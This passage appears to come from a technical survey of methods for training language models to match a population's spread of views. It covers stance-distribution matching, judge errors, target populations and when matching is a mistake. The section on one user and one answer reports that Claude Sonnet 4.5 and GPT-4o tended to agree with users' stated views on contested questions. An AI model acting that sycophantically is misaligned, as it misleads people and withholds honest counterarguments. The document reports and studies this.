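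The loss needs a normalising constant for each prompt, which FlowRL estimates with an additional network. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing the network's output with random noise did not lower average accuracy in mathematics, which was 36.2% with noise and 35.6% with the network. In FlowRL's training log, the updates became extremely large on 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL instead estimates the constant from the group of answers sampled for each prompt, which made training stable. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, 144 points above FlowRL. The experiments measured how well models solved problems and got other models to produce harmful output, but did not compare the models' answers with a population's views.

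To match human views with any of the three methods, a developer would have to build the target distribution into the reward. For inverse probability scaling, the reward would be the share of people who hold the view. For FlowRL and GFlowRL, it would be the same score that makes the RLHF optimum equal a chosen target. That score requires a target probability for each whole response, which is harder to supply than a view's share because the developer would also have to decide how to divide that share among all the ways of wording the view.

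## How can free-text answers be matched to a distribution of views?

Survey answers are easy to count because there are only a few options, but an assistant writes paragraphs, and two replies in favour of closing a street to cars may not share a sentence. Before a developer can compare such replies with the views of a town where 60% want the street closed and 40% want it open, each reply has to be labelled with the view it expresses. Jo's game-show questions avoid most of this difficulty because an answer of one or two words can almost serve as its own label. For longer text, the label can come from a rule, a token that the model writes before it answers, or a second model that reads the reply.

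### Constraints on averages

The oldest of these methods predates chat assistants. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced *generation with distributional control* in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021). They wanted to control properties that no single text can have, such as an even split between men and women among the people a model writes about. The developer chooses features $\phi_i(y)$, which are numbers that a program can compute from a text $y$, and sets the average that each should have. Many distributions have those averages. The method picks the one closest to the original model, as measured by the KL divergence from the target to that model. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, give its form as

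$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(y)\Big),$$

where the coefficients $w_i$ take whatever values produce the desired averages. The exponential comes from the constraints. At the closest distribution, moving a little probability between two texts can't reduce the divergence unless it also changes one of the averages, so $\log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has to be a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

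For our residents, let $\phi$ be 1 if a reply favours closure and 0 otherwise, and suppose 90% of the original model's replies favour closure. The odds of 9 must fall to 1.5, so $e^w = 1/6$ and $w$ is about −1.79. Rescaling multiplies the probability of every reply for closure by 2/3 and of every reply against it by 4, so the relative frequency of any two arguments for closure stays the same.

This formula can score a text but can't generate one token by token, so the developer still has to train a model to approximate it. The original method minimised the KL divergence from the target to the model. Go and colleagues extended it to a family of divergences with *f-DPG*, which samples texts from the model and rewards each one according to the ratio between its target probability $p$ and its current probability $\pi$. The table shows the rewards, omitting constants, for a text the model produces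 far too rarely and for one it produces twice as often as it should.

| Divergence | Reward | $p/\pi = 1000$ | $p/\pi = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, target to model (forward) | $p/\pi$ | 1000 | 0.5 |
| KL, model to target (reverse) | $\log(p/\pi)$ | 6.9 | −0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log(1 + p/\pi) - \log 2$ | 6.2 | −0.29 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if too rare, −0.5 if too common | 0.5 | −0.5 |

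MaD-RL's rewards follow the same pattern as f-DPG's, but they use the share of replies that fall in each category, while f-DPG needs the probability of each individual text.

Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on thirteen tasks, which included reducing gender and religious bias, keeping summaries factual and writing code that compiles. Their models had between 127 million and 1.5 billion parameters. No divergence was best on every task. Jensen-Shannon often beat forward KL by a wide margin, even when forward KL was the measure of success. This could not happen with perfect training, because all four divergences have the same optimum whenever the model can represent the target. The table suggests that it probably happens in practice because, with forward KL, one very under-represented text can outweigh everything else in a batch and make the updates erratic.

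The main limitation for an assistant is that the developer can specify only the averages. Dierking and colleagues point out that the method has no place for a separate reward, such as one for helpful replies. The method also needs, for every prompt, one fewer constraint than there are views, and the experiments in this line of work that used prompts had only one constraint each.

### Maximising reward with a target for the shares

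Dierking and colleagues combine a target distribution with the usual RLHF objective. Each reply $y$ expresses one view $s(y)$, and $p_\pi(s)$ is the share of the policy's replies that express view $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of the KL-penalised objective $J_\lambda(\pi)$, subject to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the target distribution and $\varepsilon$ is how large a mismatch the developer will accept.

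We saw earlier that any policy falls short of the RLHF optimum by $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from that optimum. The task is therefore to find the policy closest to the RLHF optimum among those with acceptable shares. The divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{RLHF}}) + \sum_s p_\pi(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RLHF}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

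The part before the plus sign depends on how often the policy expresses each view, and the rest depends on how it words them. Since the constraint applies only to the shares, changing the wording has a cost and no benefit. This gives the paper's first theorem, that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y)\, \frac{p^*(s(y))}{p_{\text{RLHF}}(s(y))}.$$

The constraint changes how often each view appears but keeps the relative probabilities of replies within each view the same as under RLHF. Without a reward, the solution would be the same as in generation with distributional control.

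The second theorem gives the shares $p^*$. It is easier to state if we replace the strict limit with a penalty of weight $\mu$ on the mismatch (the paper uses its inverse, $\eta$). The shares are then

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu}{\lambda + \mu}.$$

This is a weighted geometric average of the RLHF shares and the target. The shares equal the target if the developer accepts no mismatch, and they stay at the RLHF optimum if it is already within the limit.

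Suppose the RLHF optimum is 98% "close it" and 2% "keep it open", and the target is 60/40. The odds of "close it" are 49 at the RLHF optimum and 1.5 at the target. If $\mu$ equals $\lambda$, the new odds are $\sqrt{49 \times 1.5}$, or about 8.6, which is a split of about 90/10. If $\mu$ is nine times $\lambda$, the odds are $49^{0.1} \times 1.5^{0.9}$, or about 2.1, which is a split of about 68/32. Each "keep it open" reply is then about 16 times as likely as it was at the RLHF optimum, whether its argument is good or poor. To reach 61/39, $\mu$ must be about 99 times $\lambda$.

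The penalty also protects minority views when the KL weight is very small. In ordinary RLHF, a view whose best reply scores lower than another view's loses all its probability as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With $\mu$ held fixed, the shares instead approach

$$p^*(s) \propto q(s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{M_s}{\mu}\right),$$

where $M_s$ is the highest score of any reply that expresses view $s$. If the best "close it" reply scores 0.405 more than the best "keep it open" reply, the limit is 69/31 when $\mu$ is 1. When $\mu$ is 0.1, it is 99/1. The minority view never disappears completely, but it keeps a useful share only if $\mu$ is large compared with the gaps in reward.

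This approach avoids a flaw of preference matching, which gives a view a larger share if there are more ways to word it. Here, splitting one reply into several wordings doesn't change the view's share, as long as their combined starting probability and their rewards stay the same. The theorems assume that every reply expresses exactly one view and that the mapping from replies to views is correct.

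### Stance-distribution matching

Dierking and colleagues turn this objective into a training method, *stance-distribution matching*, for values with two opposite ends, such as deferring to leaders and giving everyone an equal voice. It works in four steps:

- A relevance judge reads each training question and rates from 0 to 3 how differently people at the two ends would answer it. Only questions rated 2 or 3 count toward the target.
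- The policy writes eight replies to each question. A stance judge places each reply on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 for balanced or neutral replies, or flags it as malformed. Both judges are GPT-5.6-Luna with different prompts.
- The software keeps a running count of the scores, which covers roughly the last 256 replies to all relevant questions. A reply with score $s$ earns $\mu\,[\log q(s) - \log \hat{p}(s)]$, where $\hat{p}$ is the running estimate of the shares. This is the reverse-KL reward from MaD-RL, and the software adds it to the score from an ordinary reward model. Malformed replies earn less than any usable reply could.
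- The policy is updated in the style of *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move a model. As in GRPO, each reply competes with the other seven replies to the same question.

The preliminary test consists of two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, a reward model gave higher scores to answers nearer one end of one value, while the target applied to a different value.

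| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded side | achievement and competition | enjoyment over restraint |
| Default probability of the rewarded side | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| Value with a target | deference to authority | individual against group |
| KL divergence from the target | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

Both runs increased the reward and moved the other value closer to its target, so training can make some progress on both goals at once. The researchers invented the targets, which were symmetrical and gave no weight to the neutral score of 4, so the runs don't test whether the method can reproduce a real population's views.

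The second run is less encouraging than its divergence suggests. Dierking and colleagues say the gain came mainly from fewer neutral replies, which fell from 24% to 14%. Because the target for neutral replies is almost zero, that fall alone should have lowered the divergence by about 0.54, but the divergence fell by only 0.45. The match among replies that took a side must therefore have become slightly worse. The paper offers the plausible explanation that many questions about individuals and groups also involve enjoyment and restraint, so the reward model was pushing the same replies in the direction it rewarded.

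### Matching each question or the whole set

The theorems concern the mix of views on each prompt, but the training method matches only the mix pooled over all relevant prompts. Suppose the target is 60/40 on each of ten questions. A model that always takes the majority side on six of them and the minority side on the other four matches the pooled target perfectly. Its total variation distance is 0.4 on each of the six questions and 0.6 on each of the four, for an average of 0.48. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the pooled KL divergence never exceeds the average of the divergences on single questions, so matching every question guarantees a pooled match but not the reverse.

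They nevertheless consider the pooled target arguably more natural for broad values. A target for each prompt requires a model to vary its answer when someone repeats a question, while users may care more about whether both sides of a value appear in the right proportions across all of the model's advice. That is reasonable for a choice like whether to plan trips in detail or leave them open, where no single question matters much, but it is much less convincing for a contested public question. If thousands of residents ask whether to close the street and all of them read an argument for closure, it doesn't help that the assistant takes the other side on parking. The residents may also split 60/40 on the street and 20/80 on parking, and one pooled target can't represent both. Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism for each prompt, so a pooled match doesn't satisfy their definition.

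The practical case for pooling is stronger. If the true split is 60/40, the share of one view among eight replies has a standard error of 17 percentage points, compared with 3 points among 256 independent replies. Estimating the mix separately for every question would take far more samples and calls to the judge.

Pooling doesn't solve the problem of missing answers, however. If all eight replies to a question take the same side equally strongly, subtracting the group's average still cancels their stance reward. Even when the running count shows that a view is too rare, training does almost nothing to correct this on questions where the model is completely one-sided. Most of the learning has to come from questions on which the replies already differ. A developer can check whether the model has stayed one-sided on some questions by sampling many replies to each test question and reporting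 the distance for each question as well as the pooled distance. Dierking and colleagues report only the pooled distributions.

### Choosing the label before writing

Training doesn't need a judge if the model states the label itself. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) builds on GDPO, the method in which a model writes a belief before its reply. It adds a *steering token* to the vocabulary for each attribute, such as "male" or "female". A KL loss trains the probabilities of these tokens toward the target, and a second loss, *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, trains the model to write text that fits the token. This second loss treats each response as desirable or undesirable by itself instead of comparing it with another.

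They tested the method on 39 occupations in the United Kingdom and the United States. For gender, the target was either the real share of men and women in the occupation or an even split. For race and the sentiment of the text, it was always an even split. The table shows the average error in the share of each attribute, measured over 100 responses per occupation and averaged over six datasets.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
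|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.280 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| DPO | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| Steering tokens | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Stating the target in the prompt slightly increased the average error for every model, which agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding for GPT-4o. DPO's average error was even higher for three of the four models. When the target was an even split between men and women, DPO's error was 0.500 for all four models, the same as if every person in an occupation had the same gender.

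Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions achieved most of the improvement, as we would expect from its loss. Steering tokens did better than supervised fine-tuning in 19 of 24 comparisons. Their advantage was clearest on real-world gender shares in the United States, where they lowered the error of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.247 to 0.086. For even gender splits, supervised fine-tuning was better in four of eight comparisons. The lowest errors are also close to the limit of what this test can detect, because a model with an exactly 50% chance of producing each gender would still have an average error of about 0.04 over 100 responses.

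The method transfers to views in principle, but it was tested on gender, which is easier because it usually takes one word to express. A position on a street closure can be partial, conditional or implied. Jiang and colleagues tested with new phrasings of the prompts that seem to cover the same occupations as the training prompts, so the results don't show that a model can infer the right shares for a new subject. The training data must also contain labelled responses in the target proportions for each prompt. The token removes the need for a judge during training, but someone still has to check that the text after it expresses the right view.

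### Matching style instead of views

A model's text can be close to human text in distribution without matching anyone's opinions. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's replies resemble what people would write in the same kind of conversation. They sort human responses in English and Chinese into "buckets" by language, type of exchange and length, and record the range of various linguistic features in each bucket. Supervised training gives every bucket equal total weight, so common kinds of conversation don't dominate. A later stage, *Human-Distribution Preference Optimization* (HDPO), adds to DPO a penalty for responses whose features fall outside the human range.

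PolyAlign's methods had the best combined score for usefulness and naturalness in seven of eight tests on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Most of the reliable gain came from the supervised stage. But the penalty does not train a model to match the shares of different human responses. It is zero for any response whose features lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of human responses, so a model that always wrote the most typical response would have no penalty. For each pair of responses, the penalty is also linear in the probability of choosing one over the other, so it is lowest when the model always chooses the one closer to the human range. Expected reward has the same problem. None of the features measures which side a response takes, so a model that always argues for closure in natural prose would count as a success under PolyAlign.

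Sai Teja and colleagues had people and two language models rate the same methods, and the conclusion depended on the judge. The people rated HDPO highest in both languages. Llama 3.3 70B rated it close to the supervised methods, but Qwen3 30B gave it much lower scores for usefulness and for faithfulness to the human distribution. Sai Teja and colleagues suspect that language-model judges prefer a familiar assistant style.

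### How a judge's errors change the shares

When a judge labels replies during training, its errors become errors in the model's distribution. Suppose it recognises "close it" replies with probability $a$ and "keep it open" replies with probability $b$. If the true share of "close it" is $p$, the judge will count

$$a\,p + (1 - b)(1 - p).$$

Training that works perfectly will make this count equal to the target $t$, so the true share will be

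$$p = \frac{t - (1 - b)}{a + b - 1}.$$

The table shows the true split once training has brought the measured share as close to the target as it can get.

| Target | Judge's errors | True split after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 10% of replies on each side | 62.5/37.5 |
| 60/40 | 20% of "keep it open" replies only | 50/50 |
| 95/5 | 10% of replies on each side | 100/0 |

Errors that are equally common in both directions do little harm when the target is fairly even. Errors in one direction do more harm, and a judge might easily make them, for example by mistaking cautious opposition for support. The last row shows the most worrying case, in which the judge labels 10% of replies as expressing the minority view even if none do. Because 10% is above the 5% target, training keeps reducing the minority view's share until no replies express it.

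An evaluation that uses the same judge would show a perfect match in all but the last case. Dierking and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna both to train their models and to produce the final stance distributions, so their results show that the policy moved toward the target as measured by that judge. They acknowledge this and propose testing the method with better-validated judges. GPT-4o mini had difficulty identifying the exact ratings behind GDPO's film reviews, which suggests that a judge's errors can be common.

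If people label a sample of replies, a developer can estimate $a$ and $b$ and use the formula to correct the counts. But the estimates may go out of date, because training changes the replies and rewards any wording that the judge places in an under-represented category, even when the judge misclassifies it. The developer would need to repeat the human labeling during training and use a different judge for the final test. Using one judge for both the model's replies and people's own written answers could cancel some of the errors, if it misclassifies both in the same way.

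### Replies that state several views

Even a judge that read every reply correctly would need a rule for replies that don't fit one view. Assistants often set out both sides of a contested question, while most survey questions make people choose. Suppose half of a model's replies are balanced, 30% favour closing the street and 20% favour keeping it open, while the target is 60% for closing and 40% for keeping it open. Three reasonable rules for handling the balanced replies give very different distances from the target.

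| Treatment of balanced replies | Measured shares | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60/40 | 0 |
| Count half toward each side | 55/45 | 0.05 |
| Give them their own category, with a target of zero | 30/20, and 50 balanced | 0.50 |

Leaving out balanced replies makes the model look perfect, even though half of its users never get an answer that takes a side. If the judge instead splits each reply according to how much it supports each side, a model can match the target by writing the same 60/40 essay every time. That essay may be a good example of Overton pluralism, but the model's answers don't vary the way the residents' answers do.

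Giving balanced replies their own category avoids both problems but requires a target for that category. Dierking and colleagues set it to zero. Their judge gives a score of 4 to both even-handed replies and neutral ones that engage neither side, so training discourages both. If a reply describes both sides and then commits to one, the judge scores it by that commitment. A reply that only says the answer depends on context, without applying this to the situation in the question, counts as malformed and earns the lowest reward. These rules make sense for measuring whether a model takes a side, but for an assistant they could penalise a careful answer that many users would prefer.

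People's own free-text answers, some of which will also be conditional or undecided, could provide a better target for the balanced category. If 15% of residents say that it depends on the bus service, a matched model should give that answer about 15% of the time. A multiple-choice poll without such an option can't provide that figure, because those residents either had to pick a side or were left out of the count.

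## Whose distribution should be the target, and when is matching it a mistake?

The training methods all take the target shares as given. If 60% of a town's residents want a street closed to cars and 40% want it open, the target is 60/40. But that figure depends on decisions about who counts, when to ask them and how to word the question. Even when a developer has chosen the target well, an assistant that matches it may serve its users worse than one that doesn't.

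### What a target has to specify

Suppose the town has 10,000 residents. Of the 2,000 who live beside the street, 20% want it closed, perhaps because they would lose their parking. Of the other 8,000, 70% want it closed. That makes 400 + 5,600 = 6,000 people in favour, or 60%. If the developer instead gives the two groups equal weight, because the closure would affect the people beside the street most, support falls to 45% and is no longer a majority.

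The developer also has to decide whether commuters and shopkeepers from outside the town count. The survey date matters because opinion changes, for instance after a trial closure, while the model keeps the old shares until someone retrains it. The list of options matters too, because adding "close it at weekends" to the questionnaire would probably draw people away from both other answers.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that averaging groups' answer shares, weighted by group size, gives the population's shares only if every person belongs to exactly one group. The groups in SubPOP overlap, since a Southerner can also be a Hindu or earn less than $30,000, so nobody can recover the national result this way.

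Wu and Bodhwani also sorted published work on matching shares by the reference population it used. Ten of the 18 entries use countries or regions, five use subgroups and three use an undivided population (a paper can have several entries). Countries are convenient because international surveys report results by country, but an assistant with users all over the world has no obvious country to match.

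### When a perfect total hides failure

A model can match the total for a population exactly and still be far off for every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups, 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. The model swaps the groups' views, so it gets the total of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The errors cancel only because the groups are the same size. If the group that favours A grows to 60% of the population, the true total rises to 56% while the model's falls to 44%. A model with the right shares for each group would stay accurate whatever the groups' sizes, as long as someone updated the group weights. Checking each group therefore also protects a survey predictor against changes in the population's make-up.

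The reversal requires the model to have some sign of which group it is dealing with, such as a label in the prompt or a user's dialect. Without one, a matched model would give both groups the 50/50 answer and be 0.3 away from each, and no single target could be closer to both.

### How sampling error limits small groups

Smaller groups expose more errors, but the survey itself becomes less accurate as they shrink. If the true share of an option is $p$ and $n$ randomly chosen people answer, the observed share has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average size of the error is about 0.8 times that. The expected total variation distance between the survey and the truth is therefore roughly

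$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}.$$

With four equally popular options and 100 respondents, each surveyed share has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points and differs from the true share by about 3.5 points on average. Half the sum of four such errors is about 7 points, or 0.07, so a model that had learned the true shares would score about 0.07 against this survey. To score 0, it would have to reproduce the survey's sampling errors.

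Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the error, so a poll of 1,600 people has an expected distance of only 0.017. But if a researcher splits those people by four age bands, two sexes and eight regions, each of the 64 groups has about 25 members and the expected distance rises to 0.14. Weighting can increase the error further. If half of the respondents count three times as much as the other half, and the weights are unrelated to people's answers, 100 respondents give an estimate only about as precise as one from 80 equally weighted respondents.

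Sampling error also makes groups look more different than they are. If two groups have identical views and 25 respondents each, their observed shares will differ by about 0.20 on average, and a model trained on those shares will learn a disagreement that doesn't exist. A developer can reduce this by borrowing information from larger groups, as Distribution Shift Alignment does, or by merging groups until the differences between them are clearly larger than chance would produce. Reporting the survey's expected error next to the model's distance also helps. None of these steps corrects for people who refuse to take surveys, whose views may differ from those of respondents.

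### From matched questions to coherent respondents

Even a model that matches the distribution of answers to every question in every group may not produce believable people. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) shows this with two yes-or-no questions. In one population, half the people answer yes to both and half answer no to both. In the other, half answer yes only to the first and half answer yes only to the second. Both questions split 50/50 in both populations, but no person in one has the same pair of answers as anyone in the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of answer pairs is log 2, the largest possible value.

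This matters for researchers studying which views go together, and for assistants that answer several questions in one conversation. Huang and colleagues, who also developed Distribution Shift Alignment, propose FullRespondent-LLM (FR-LLM). They fine-tune one model on single answers to learn how often people choose each option. They fine-tune a second on complete questionnaires to predict each answer from the person's background and earlier answers, shuffling the questions so that the model doesn't depend on their order. The second model then generates 16 candidate sets of answers for each simulated person.

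The last step reweights whole questionnaires until their totals match the first model's predictions. Suppose the candidate questionnaires for our town ask about bus lanes as well as closing the street. Of these, 60% say yes to both proposals, 10% only to closing the street, 10% only to bus lanes and 20% to neither. Each proposal then has 70% support, while the first model predicts 60%. Multiplying a questionnaire's weight by 0.75 for every yes, and then rescaling, changes the four shares to about 49%, 11%, 11% and 29%, so both proposals have 60% support. The odds ratio between the answers, which measures how strongly they go together, is still 12. Of all the distributions with the required totals, this one is the closest to the original candidates, measured by the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one.

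Huang and colleagues tested the method on 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey (ESS) and 12 questions about teachers' confidence in their own teaching from TALIS 2018, an international teacher survey. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on the hardest test, in which both the questions and the countries were new. Lower is better in every column. For each survey, the first two columns give the Jensen-Shannon divergence for single questions and for combinations of answers to related questions. The third gives the error in *Cronbach's alpha*, a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions. Alpha is near zero when the answers are unrelated.

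| | ESS, single | ESS, combined | ESS, alpha | TALIS, single | TALIS, combined | TALIS, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 | 0.078 | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Trained on single questions | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 | 0.018 | 0.159 | 0.776 |
| Trained on questions in a fixed order | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.095 |
| FR-LLM | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.001 |

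Training on single questions matched each question as well as FR-LLM did, but the simulated teachers' answers had almost none of the consistency of real teachers' answers. FR-LLM had the lowest error on combined answers and on alpha across all twelve combinations of survey, model and test. The near-perfect error of 0.001 comes from one group of four questions, and the other model in the study, Ministral-3-8B, had an error of 0.045 on the same test.

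Most of the gain in consistency came from training on complete questionnaires. In an ESS test with new questions but familiar countries, the second model's unweighted candidates lowered the error in alpha from 0.363 to 0.076. Reweighting barely changed that error (0.078) but lowered the divergence for combined answers from 0.028 to 0.022. With only 1,000 training respondents, the method still lowered the divergence for combined answers from 0.042 to 0.022.

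The test of coherence is narrower than the method's name suggests. The method generates complete questionnaires, but the new ESS questions came in six pairs, so the test compared only two related answers at a time. It doesn't establish that a simulated person's values fit together across all 21 questions. The gap between simulated and real respondents is also still large. On combined answers, FR-LLM differed from ESS respondents by 0.021, while two random samples of those respondents differed from each other by less than 0.001.

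### Harmful views and false beliefs

A model that matches a population perfectly will give harmful answers as often as people do. Sorensen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest first limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers. If 5% of our residents want to slash the tyres of any car that uses the street, the developer can drop that answer and rescale the others. The resulting distribution is 0.05 away from that of the full population, the same as the share removed.

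That is a good reply when the harmful view is rare, but popularity can't be the only test of what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if significant parts of the population agree with it, and they allow for further restrictions such as safety. If 40% of people support persecuting a minority, only those restrictions exclude the view. The developer then has to judge which views are acceptable, which no opinion survey can settle, and match the distribution of only the remaining views.

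Matching also makes sense only for questions without an established correct answer. If a fifth of the population believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous, an assistant that matches this distribution would misinform a fifth of the people who ask about it. A model that predicts survey results needs neither restriction, because its user wants to know how many people hold a view, even if the view is ugly or mistaken.

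### Unequal conditions behind the shares

Suppose the residents beside the street are poorer than the rest of the town, and the council has ignored them for years. Some may have stopped following local politics, and others may never have heard of an option that would suit them. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, argue that inequality shapes distributions of opinion in this way, so a model that copies them can reproduce exclusion while appearing neutral. They draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how some people gain more authority than others to define which positions are legitimate.

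Ratto and colleagues propose weighting views by considerations such as expertise and fairness, as well as by how many people hold them. Their system would also show users which populations contributed to an answer, and could let users choose among populations. They have not yet tested these ideas.

But whoever sets the weights can decide which side wins, as in the shift from 60% to 45% in our town. Ratto and colleagues accept that the weights are policy choices that statistics can't settle. Counting every person equally is a policy choice too, with the advantage that people already know the rule from elections. If a developer uses other weights, publishing the unweighted shares as well would show everyone what the weights changed. Such a correction would be an error when predicting a survey, because the survey will record what people say under the conditions they live in.

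### One user and one answer

Someone who asks an assistant a question sees one answer, not the distribution. If the assistant matches a 60/40 split on closing the street, four in ten residents who ask hear only the case for keeping it open. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, add that an assistant can match the overall shares just by agreeing with everyone. The table shows how often three assistants would answer "close it", and an evaluator who checks only the overall share sees only the first column.

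| | All residents | Residents who want it closed | Residents who want it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws an answer at random, 60/40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agrees with each user | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Always gives the majority view | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The assistant that agrees with everyone has a total variation distance of zero overall, but it never offers anyone a reason to reconsider. As with reversed groups, an evaluator can test for this by stating a view in the prompt, from each side in turn, and checking whether the answer shares shift toward it. The agreeable assistant's distance from 60/40 would be 0.4 with users in the majority and 0.6 with users in the minority. In a small test by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow users' views on contested questions, and both scored low on revising a position for good reasons.

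Random draws pass this test, and there is a reasonable case for them. Suppose one in ten users adopts whatever view the assistant gives. If it always gives the majority view, support for closure rises from 60% to 64%. If it instead picks a side at random, 60/40, as many people switch in one direction as in the other and support stays at 60%, provided both sides' arguments are equally persuasive. An assistant that takes sides at random this way has less influence on the town as a whole than one that always takes the same side. But this does little for the individual resident, who still hears only one argument and can't know that a neighbour heard the opposite.

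### When answers should be predictable

Two residents who ask whether they may drive down the same closed street at night should get the same answer, and so should two applicants with identical claims for a parking permit. Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. Variation also makes an assistant harder to check, because a bad reply could be a fault or just an unlikely draw.

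A developer could match the distribution of human views only on questions where people reasonably disagree and consistency doesn't matter. This would require a way to recognise those questions, like the relevance judge in stance-distribution matching, and its mistakes would give people random answers where they need dependable ones. The developer could also sample one stance for each user and keep it, so that someone who asks twice doesn't get opposite advice, but that user would then always hear the same side.

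### Groups as stereotypes

Matching smaller groups is the remedy for a misleading total, but it can caricature those groups. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe, and Wu and Bodhwani note that a model may respond strongly to a label while exaggerating real differences. In GlobalOpinionQA, for example, simulated Russians condemned sex between unmarried adults far more often than surveyed Russians did.

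Training on real survey answers is the best available reply, because the target includes the disagreement within each group. Huang and colleagues tested whether it helps by changing details such as education, age or place of residence in ESS profiles and comparing the shift in a model's average answers with the real difference between such groups. The error was 0.262 points on the response scale with prompting alone, 0.169 with ordinary training on single questions and 0.164 with FR-LLM, which models complete respondents. Training removed a little over a third of the error, and modelling complete respondents added almost nothing. For a combined change of residence and gender, ordinary training did better than FR-LLM.

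Wu and Bodhwani consider the labels most defensible for defining and checking a reference population, rather than for assuming what a member of a group thinks. Ratto and colleagues advise against inferring protected identities unless they are relevant and the user has supplied them. An assistant that guesses a user's religion and draws from that group's answers would go against both recommendations, even if it matched the group's distribution of answers perfectly.

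### Showing several views or following the user's

An assistant can set out several views in one reply (Overton pluralism) or argue from the view a user asks for (steerable pluralism), instead of picking a side at random.

If every resident gets both arguments about the street, everyone sees the minority's case. But equal space can create false balance by making a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest presenting each answer with its level of support or certainty, although they noted in 2024 that this was difficult for models. For our town, the reply could explain both positions and add that 60% of residents favour closure. The reader would then learn the survey result without the model having to sample from it, which models do less well than stating shares. Quoting an actual poll would be safer than having the model estimate the figure. The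 reply should also distinguish public support from evidence, since many people can be wrong.

Following a stated view suits a user who already has a task in mind. A resident writing to the council to oppose the closure needs arguments for that side, and an assistant that draws its position at random would argue for the wrong one 60% of the time. But the request has to be explicit. Someone who mentions cycling to work hasn't asked to hear only the case for closure, and an assistant that guesses at people's views comes close to agreeing with everyone.

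Random draws therefore have fairly few uses in an assistant. They work best when a user wants one definite suggestion, has expressed no view, and would be well served by any of several answers, as when asking how to spend a free afternoon. Simulating survey respondents is a much stronger use, because the user wants the distribution itself.

### What developers' policies ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and the defaults for contested questions are objectivity and balance, not answers in proportion to public opinion. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its document, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of its firmer rules. Users and developers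 can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference just from what it thinks someone wants to hear. The rule therefore allows steering on request but rules out the agreeable assistant in the table. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec already took this approach. The commentator Mowshowitz listed its headings in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and they included one rule about assuming an objective point of view and another about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

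Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is more detailed on politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information, generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. The constitution also suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and looking for the best way to respond to all of them. Like distributional alignment, this treats a reply as a policy across many conversations, but the aim is to serve varied users well rather than to produce varied responses.

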